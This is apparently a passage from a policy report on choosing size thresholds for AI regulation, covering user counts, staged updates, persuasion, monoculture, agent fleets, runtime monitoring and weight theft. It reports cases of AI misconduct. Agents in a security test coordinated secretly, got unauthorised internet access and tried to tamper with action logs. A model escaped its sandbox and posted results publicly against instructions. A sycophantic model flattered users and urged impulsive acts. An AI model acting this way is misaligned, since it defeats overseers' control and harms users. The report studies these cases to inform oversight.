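Bergson and colleagues' estimate describes psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's describes all users in one week, so the researchers' view that the two agree is doubtful. They note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery, but say their design cannot show causation. ChatGPT's audience was growing over the same period, so later years would probably have produced more cases even if the model had never changed.

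Clinicians disagree about how visible the problem is. The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. The Vanderbilt team began its study because it had seen a rise in patients with delusions about AI. Both accounts could be accurate. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is less than one a month at a large medical centre, and a doctor who never asks about chatbots would notice even fewer.

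This kind of harm should rise in proportion to the number of users if new users resemble existing ones, but they may not. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a test in which three versions of ChatGPT often responded badly to messages typical of psychosis. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, and according to the summary, poorer people may be more likely to be at risk of psychosis. If a service grows mainly by adding free users, harm could therefore grow somewhat faster than the number of users.

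The rate of harm can also change faster than the number of users. OpenAI estimates that one update in 2025 cut the rate of inadequate answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. From then until December 2026, the number of users grew by half. If the improvement lasted and the mix of conversations stayed the same, the total number of inadequate answers would have fallen by nearly half. OpenAI was assessing its own product by its own definition of a good answer, but the example shows why a user count works better for deciding whom to inspect than for judging whether harm is increasing.

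A defender of chatbots could reply that benefits also grow with the number of users. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to talk and guide them towards professional help. If it helps ten people for every one it harms, doubling the audience doubles both numbers, and the service remains worth having. This is a good argument against capping the number of users, but a much weaker one against a duty that prevents some of the harm without reducing the benefits, because doubling the audience also doubles the harm the duty prevents.

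Some duties, however, would also take away benefits. A rule that made chatbots end every conversation that mentioned suicide would cut off people the conversation was helping. If the rule did more harm per user than it prevented, applying it to a larger service would increase the net harm.

### Are larger services safer?

A large provider may be safer per user than many small ones, because it can spread the cost of safety work over more users. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them helped with its mental health research over a few months in 2025. The firm with the homework app and three million pupils could hardly afford such a network. It might rent a model through an API and assume that the safeguards came with it.

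In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times through an API. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The models answered the riskiest questions directly 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the APIs. In the next-riskiest category, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%.

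The test used the APIs without any added instructions, so a careful app maker would probably do better. A direct answer isn't always bad, since telling a user who asked for advice to call a crisis line counts as one. A large company's own service isn't always more cautious, either, since Gemini answered slightly more questions directly on its website than through its API. Still, the results suggest that much of the protection comes from the service around the model, and a small company may never add it.

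That creates a problem for rules that cover only large services. Suppose a rule halves these services' rate of direct answers to the riskiest questions, from 4.6% to 2.3%, but annoys some users into leaving for apps with no safeguards of their own. If more than about 10% of these questions moved to such apps, the total number of direct answers would rise. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring every companion or advice app to provide a cheap, basic safeguard, such as a working referral to a crisis line, and requiring the expensive research and audits only of the largest.

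For mental health, it is usually most useful to count one service's users, because the service determines what a distressed person sees. If the fault is in the model's training, the count should include the users of every app that runs the model. Neither count distinguishes someone who asks for a recipe once a month from someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and is probably at greater risk.

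### A bad update for everyone

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

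ChatGPT had about 500 million active users when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If all of them had used the updated version, and it had pushed one in 100,000 into a crisis, 5,000 people would have needed help at about the same time. That rate is invented, and not all of them would have used ChatGPT during the few days the update was live.

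The fault came from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same result, because users liked the sycophancy.

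Expected harm from a bad update is proportional to the number of people who receive it. Because everyone receives the same fault within a day or two, clinics may also be unable to absorb the extra cases. If 50 companies had each served ten million people with their own model, one bad update would have reached only ten million. But as a single provider, OpenAI could withdraw its version from everyone in a day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw a bad version at all.

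Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage. If OpenAI had given the new version to 1% of its users for the same few days, it would have reached at most five million people. But a staged release also makes rare faults harder to spot. If one user in 100,000 reported a fault, OpenAI would still have received about 50 reports, but a fault that affects one user in ten million might not have appeared at all.

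A duty to release in stages suits a size threshold especially well, because a service with 500 million users can withhold an update from 99% of them and still learn from five million, while one with 10,000 users would learn very little from the remaining 100. The duty would have to cover minor updates as well as major launches, because OpenAI had expected this update to be "fairly subtle". The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments before some launches, but these might not cover such an update, since a company could sincerely believe that adjusting its chatbot's personality didn't require one.

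The right count for this kind of fault is everyone who receives the same version. In April 2025 the faulty version was in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's user count was a reasonable guide. If a developer changes a model that hundreds of other apps also use, the total should include those apps' users.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in elections

The threat model in the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assumes that chatbots can shift their users' opinions, which they have done in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a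 control group, agreement rose by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points.

Training compute had a fairly small effect on persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that a tenfold increase would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. They also built a scoring model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. It raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that training Llama 3.1 8B took about a thirteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A compute threshold would therefore be a poor way to find persuasive models.

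AI now also persuades better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional fundraisers. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers. It also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as fundraisers from a firm that used to collect for the charity.

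AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly. The models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. In the first set of experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers contacted participants in the later experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

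A shift of 1.9 points in average agreement doesn't mean that 1.9% of people would change their vote, because someone who moves from 30 to 32 on the scale still disagrees. The participants were also paid volunteers who heard from one persuader, whereas voters hear from rival parties, newspapers and their families. And the researchers had told the models to persuade, but an ordinary chatbot with a slight political slant would mostly reveal it while helping with something else.

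Effects may also be larger outside the laboratory, because people can talk to a chatbot every week, and repeated conversations might keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the amount of exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so it can matter more for mass persuasion. This is one of the better arguments for counting users, though counting how many people discuss politics with a chatbot, and how often, would be better still.

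Whether persuasion changes who wins an election depends on the margin. Suppose 40 million people vote and one candidate would have won by two percentage points, or 800,000 votes. Each voter who switches to the rival closes the gap by two votes, so more than 400,000 would have to switch. If one in 50 users of a slanted chatbot switched, which would be a large effect, the chatbot would need to reach more than 20 million people, over half of the voters. If the margin were 0.2 points, it would need to reach just over two million.

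In hindsight, the harm to a single election is all or nothing, depending on whether a slanted chatbot changed the result. But nobody knows the margin in advance, so the chance of changing the result rises fairly steadily as more votes move. For a regulator planning ahead, the expected harm is therefore roughly proportional to the share of the electorate that the chatbot reaches.

A single EU-wide threshold is a bad measure of that share. If every voter in Ireland and nobody else in the EU used the same chatbot, it would still be far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users. For national elections, a threshold of 10% of each country's adults would make more sense.

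The direction of each chatbot's bias also matters, because the biases of different chatbots can add up or cancel out. The most relevant measure is therefore the total bias across all chatbots, which a regulator can't calculate without testing what each one tells people.

Persuasive chatbots could also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer organisations, and that conversations full of facts might leave citizens better informed. The second benefit depends on the facts being true. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the most persuasive approach, lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Participants in the later study could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. As more people used such chatbots, more would be misinformed while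 believing they had learned something.

### When every employer uses the same model

A model can also do harm by giving many organisations the same answer. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm does not malfunction and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

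In an invented example, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A human evaluator ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks the same applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Either each firm uses its own human evaluator, and the two evaluators' errors are independent of each other, or both firms use the same algorithm.

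If both firms use humans, the first hires the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm chooses between that applicant and one other, and picks the outstanding one 70% of the time. The outstanding applicant therefore finds a job in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so the outstanding applicant finds a job only if the algorithm ranks them first or second, which it does 85% of the time. The more accurate tool produces a worse result because the second firm no longer has an independent chance to correct the first firm's mistake.

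Neither firm has a reason to go back to humans, as the chance that a given firm hires the outstanding applicant shows:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Firm uses a human** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The applicant's chance of getting a job is highest, at 91%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, so algorithms do harm here only when too many firms use them.

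The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may be typical. It calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the same people can still be turned down every time, even if the market fills its jobs well on average.

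*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, examines that second problem. It compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems' errors were independent. Training systems on more of the same data reliably concentrated failures on the same people. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted the model.

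The concentration can grow quickly as a system spreads. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people. Some employers use the same screening system, and the others decide independently.

| Employers that use the shared system | Qualified applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 729 |
| 8 | 27,000 |
| 9 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 |

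The average applicant receives three wrongful rejections in every row of the table. When half the employers share a system, almost everyone still gets at least one offer. Nearly all the cases where an applicant gets no offers appear once the system covers most of the market, so this kind of harm grows much faster than the number of employers using the system.

Competing models would help less if they made the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, the remaining mistakes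 may therefore be harder to avoid by switching providers.

Models also respond similarly to questions with no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 70 models' responses to open-ended requests and found that different models often produced strikingly similar text. This supports the worry that chatbots could make people's writing and ideas more alike. The study doesn't show that this has happened, because users can reject or rewrite what a model gives them. If the effect is real, counting only one service's users would understate it, since users of rival chatbots would be getting much the same ideas.

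Shared systems also have benefits that grow with use. The algorithm in the hiring example is better than a human at spotting talent, and researchers can check one widely used system for bias more easily than they can check thousands of managers. A sensible rule would therefore let employers share a system, but it could require the vendors of the most common ones to test for people whom every system rejects and offer those people a human review.

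A trigger for such a rule should measure a model's share of the decisions in one market. The ten employers in the example are ten business customers, far below the 10,000 that the EU's AI Act mentions, and the rejected applicants may never use the model. To calculate the share, a regulator would have to learn which model each employer's software runs on, and many employers don't know.

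## Many instances run by one operator

The firm in Case D runs 100,000 instances but has no outside users, so its user count would be very low. Real companies have begun to work this way on a smaller scale. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running code. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August these agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

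### How many copies can one operator run?

The number depends on how much text the operator's chips can produce and how much each copy needs:

number of instances = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each instance

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second when it runs Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, on short requests. At 35 tokens a second per instance, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, one rack can run about 11,400 instances (400,000 ÷ 35). Nine racks, or about 650 chips, would be enough for Case D.

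Agents usually need more than that, because their input has to include long documents and records of their earlier work. When each request contains 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, Epoch AI's estimate of total output falls by a factor of 40. A rack could then run only about 290 instances, and Case D would need 350 racks, or some 25,000 chips. Running 100,000 instances could therefore require a small machine room or a large data centre, depending on how much input each request contains.

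A count of instances also leaves out speed. A fleet's equivalent in human workers is the number of instances times the tokens each one writes in a day, divided by the tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a model needs about 500,000 tokens for this, based on tests in which models attempted AI research tasks. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second produces about three million a day, enough for six people's daily work. In theory, Case D's fleet could therefore do the work of 600,000 people.

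For OpenAI, Chan and colleagues divide about 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher and get 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. They assume that models reach expert level and cost no more to run than they do today. The result depends heavily on the conversion method. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* got 80 million workers by comparing tokens with the speed of human thought, but about 100,000 by comparing the company's chips with the estimated processing power of a brain. It settled on 7 million, and only for tasks that models could already do. A law that set its threshold in "worker equivalents" would therefore lead to frequent disputes over which conversion to use.

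Speed also matters because some work has to happen in sequence. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of predictions from 2025, describes a company running a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Fifty million copies at human speed would do as much thinking in total, but the fast copies could finish a year of step-by-step reasoning in about a week.

### Why 1,000 copies don't do 1,000 times the work

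Besides sharing the same faults, copies of one model have to coordinate their work. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divided the information needed for a task among several agents and compared the team with a single agent that had all of it. Teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than the single agent's. On the harder tasks, the success rates of teams of 50 were 80% to 100% lower. The single agent's success rate was only about 15 percentage points lower on the hardest tasks than on the easiest, so most of the teams' shortfall came from coordination.

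In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as one would expect if every agent reads what all the others write. Performance rose at first as agents were added, then fell. On logic problems, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of one Llama model by 27%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could already get more than 45% of a task right. Agents that worked independently, with no check on their output, amplified errors 17-fold.

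More agents can still get more done in total. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a team from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks, but less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

These experiments used small teams and models that are now old, so their results are not an upper limit. Large fleets do best when the copies can work separately and a computer can check the results. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents reportedly found a singularity, a point where the equations break down, which could solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The run took 88 hours, used more than 130 billion tokens and cost over $40 million, according to 0dev's *OpenAI Reports Navier-Stokes Singularity Discovery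 Using 10,000 AI Agents*. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, that is about 1,000 years of work for one researcher. Nearly all of this work was discarded. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* points out that 2.7 million messages yielded one write-up and one formal proof, and that filtering is the expensive part when no machine can do it.

A much smaller team of instances can also produce a new result. In August, Anthropic described a run in which Claude improved a longstanding result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. The run used 60 subagents and 31 million tokens, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026). OpenAI's run used about 4,000 times as many tokens.

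Outside mathematics, the speed of work often depends on people and equipment. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, over half needed at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that some steps take a long time, such as training runs that last three months or more. Running more instances can't shorten these steps much.

But a fleet doesn't have to be huge to do damage. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to the security tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and each was supposed to work alone. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and tried to tamper with records of their actions. If they had been instances of Kimi K2.6 working with long inputs, four or five racks could have run them all. A trigger set at 100,000 instances would not have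 applied to them.

### Capabilities that come from outside the model

In *Position* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue that rules focused on models will miss more and more of what AI can do. Developers test a model before release, but its abilities also depend on what people later do with it. The paper calls the resulting improvements "non-model gains" and describes three sources of them.

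Inference gain comes from running a model for longer or more times, which also weakens training thresholds because it can substitute for training compute. A Qwen model with only four billion parameters matched o3-mini at its high setting by using a new method to combine many attempts.

Systems gain comes from what someone builds around a model, such as tools, instructions and ways of organising several agents. Google's Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it for cyber espionage. Such a group would add at most a few customers to a user count. Once a method like this is known, others can copy it.

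Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. Few organisations hold such assets, but a developer can't test for the resulting gains.

The paper also discusses diffusion effects, such as monoculture and chains of failures in financial markets, which arise when many AI systems are in use and interact. It links these effects to widespread deployment, but a single owner with a fleet like Case D's could produce some of them without any outside users.

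Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add four kinds of governance:

- Systems: a company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it should test the product and add safeguards. Most apps would not need this.
- Companies: a developer could require an extra internal review before anyone runs a model with extended reasoning. Stricter versions include registration or licensing.
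- Agents: each agent could have a unique identity, limits on what it can access and a standard way to communicate with others. Developers would also test agents in groups.
- Cloud providers: they could verify who their customers are and look for signs of misuse.

Rules for companies and agents would suit Case D best, since its system never reaches a customer and the firm may own its chips.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any system can do. Big Sleep and many other famous examples used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still need the best model. That is a good reason to look beyond the developer, but it also means the model's capability should remain part of the test, since a hundred thousand copies of a weak model may mostly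 repeat the same mistake.

### Compute, agents or autonomy?

Goemans and colleagues don't propose a numerical trigger. An obvious candidate is the amount of inference compute a customer buys, because cloud companies already measure it to send out bills. It would also cover an operator with no revenue and no users. But Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) that it is a poor test of whether an agent is dangerous, for four reasons:

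- Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the answer varies by method, task and model.
- Several organisations can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. Each attempt adds to the chance that one copy finds a solution, or a harmful shortcut.
- It is unclear what counts as one run, because an agent can store its results and another can use them later.
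- If an agent keeps learning as it works, it can turn long reasoning into a habit that takes very little compute.

The point about single runs matters less if the law adds up everything an operator buys in a month. The others are harder to avoid. Prices also say little about importance. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses, while OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. (OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.)

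A count of agents is easier to manipulate, though it sounds more direct. An operator can replace ten slow agents with one fast one, or give one agent the work of several. Agents also start subagents that may exist for only a few minutes, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to use the daily peak, the average or the total. Whichever they chose, they would need to update the threshold regularly, because Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of a given size to grow 3.4-fold a year.

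Osogami would instead regulate how long an agent can act without a human. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a limit on how many the agent may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, the regulator can allow 100. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a request to another program, and leave out internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

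An autonomy limit restrains a large fleet without anyone having to count its instances, because more instances need more approvals. Suppose each of Case D's 100,000 instances takes one action a minute and needs approval after every 50. The firm would have to handle 2,000 approvals a minute. If each took a person one minute, it would need 2,000 people on duty at all times. With 40 supervisors, each instance would have to run for 2,500 actions, or almost two days, between reviews. A tired supervisor may still approve everything, which would weaken the limit.

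The proposal is weakest against small increases, such as from 99 actions to 100. Each increase may look harmless even if 10,000 actions would not be, and a dangerous plan may not become apparent until late. Osogami admits to having no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance, and accepts that malicious operators would look for ways around the limit. The Hugging Face incident shows why unplanned collaboration matters. The operator thought its agents were working separately, so it would have counted each one's actions separately too.

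Chan and colleagues prefer to apply the strongest reporting and auditing duties to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some set level. A law could combine this capability test with an inference threshold and require both to be met, which would leave out large fleets of weak models. But the combined test could also miss a small, capable fleet like the one that attacked Hugging Face, so it would work better as a trigger for extra duties than as the only test of whether the law applies.

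### What hosts can measure now

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running, using the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one large provider already uses. The following are the most relevant to large fleets.

| Measurement or control | Readiness | Use for a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in each request | In use now | Adding up what a customer buys |
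| Account identity and request logs | In use now | Linking that total to a customer |
| Rate limits | In use now | Capping how fast a customer's fleet can work |
| Permissions for agents' actions | In use now | Requiring approval for risky steps |
| Logs of which parts of a model are active | About 2 to 3 years | Guessing what kind of work the fleet is doing |
| Proof that a given model ran on protected hardware | About 2 to 3 years | Checking an operator's report |
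| Cryptographic proof of each answer | About 5 to 10 years | The same, without revealing the model or the data |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative | Checking token counts against electricity |

None of the 20 counts running instances, so a regulator would have to infer the number from tokens and speed. Rate limits may be more useful in practice. Anthropic's highest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute when Ansari checked, enough for 4,000 agents that each make one short request a minute. A customer who wants 100,000 such agents has to arrange a higher limit, and the provider could then ask what the agents are for.

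These tools work much better on a host's customers than on the host itself. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 adequate against users with few resources, but only three against the most capable users. Against a state-level operator that runs the model itself, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate. A firm that rents a model through an API leaves a detailed record with its provider. If it rents bare machines instead, the provider knows how many chips it uses and for how long, but not necessarily which model it runs. If it owns the chips, outsiders depend entirely on what it reports, as they do for a leading laboratory's internal fleet.

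### Most heavy users are ordinary businesses

Large amounts of inference are becoming a normal part of office work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their output tokens with its coding agent. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If one token in 26 was output, as Epoch AI assumes, that equals about 25,000 instances writing at 35 tokens a second around the clock, or a quarter of Case D.

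The leading laboratories don't account for most AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference.

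Any search for dangerous fleets will therefore find mostly harmless ones. Suppose 50,000 companies pass an inference threshold and five of them are preparing a serious attack. If a monitoring system flags four of the five and 1% of the rest, investigators will receive four correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Some attackers won't pass the threshold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies harmful uses that need little compute and compares them with everyday jobs such as filtering spam or transcribing calls for a call centre with 20 staff.

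Someone has to look more closely to sort the alarms, and this reduces privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs. Requests can contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Goemans and colleagues report that critics consider even identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with some privacy rules. They also doubt that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

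They suggest combining weak signals. A provider would inspect a few specific logs only if an automated filter had flagged possible misuse and the customer's computing use had also jumped, and it would stop if a verified customer's normal business explained both. This is much less intrusive than reading everything, but it would miss an attacker whose use grew slowly. Monthly token totals for the largest accounts would reveal even less about customers, but they are enough for a regulator to identify which operators to contact. Requiring operators to name a responsible person and keep a tested way to shut the fleet down would place very little burden on an ordinary business.

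## Dangers present with one copy or before release

Monthly token totals would help a regulator find the largest operators, but some of the worst dangers involve very little use. A skilled attacker may need only one account. Someone who steals a model's weights never appears in the developer's user count, and a model that breaks out of a test environment may have no users yet.

### One skilled attacker

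On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on its tests, Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, given the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that these rules don't depend on legal compute thresholds, and the description of the Critical level doesn't mention customers.

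With a model like this, who has access matters more than how many people do. Anthropic's latest release follows that logic. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A count of the model's users would combine the two groups, and the small group with fewer safeguards would hardly affect the total.

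The American government has also tried to control who has access to models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April, changed the administration's attitude to AI risk. The White House called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber abilities before deployment. Then on 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock writes that this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Bullock takes no side on whether the order was wise, but objects that the government improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

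The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, because nobody can responsibly test whether a model would help an amateur make one from start to finish. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic technical training. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI has for Astra, because failing to rule out a dangerous ability does not demonstrate one. A capable model also removes fewer of the obstacles to a biological attack than to a cyberattack, since a bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while someone attacking a computer system needs little besides a computer.

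### Encryption flaws found by unreleased models

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The companies reported their findings to the American government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods.

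The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but will take time to arrive. Outsiders can't check this because nobody has named the affected algorithms.

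User counts don't measure this danger, because the people at risk are those who rely on the affected encryption, and they may never have used AI. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too, and the statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copy, just as it can't recall an open release. An open release at least lets defenders study the same model. After a theft, the developer may not know that anyone else has the model, because copying leaves the original files in place.

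Public evidence mostly concerns how model weights could be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack the systems that store weights, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws. Large files give defenders some help because they take longer to copy. A model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1% of that speed, copying would take two weeks, giving security staff much more time to notice.

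The cryptographic discoveries make model theft more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI can secure their researchers' notes, but someone who stole one of the models might use it to find the same weaknesses. The companies say they have tightened security around both the findings and their most capable models.

A model with no customers can still have its weights stolen, because they have to be stored somewhere, and an unreleased model may be the most valuable to steal. Wide deployment adds somewhat to the risk, because a developer that serves customers through several cloud companies has to keep weights in more data centres, within reach of more people.

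### Failures inside the laboratory

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what happened when staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the idea and used it.

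OpenAI had tested the model beforehand but had missed this kind of behaviour. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the replay was small and OpenAI was assessing its own work.

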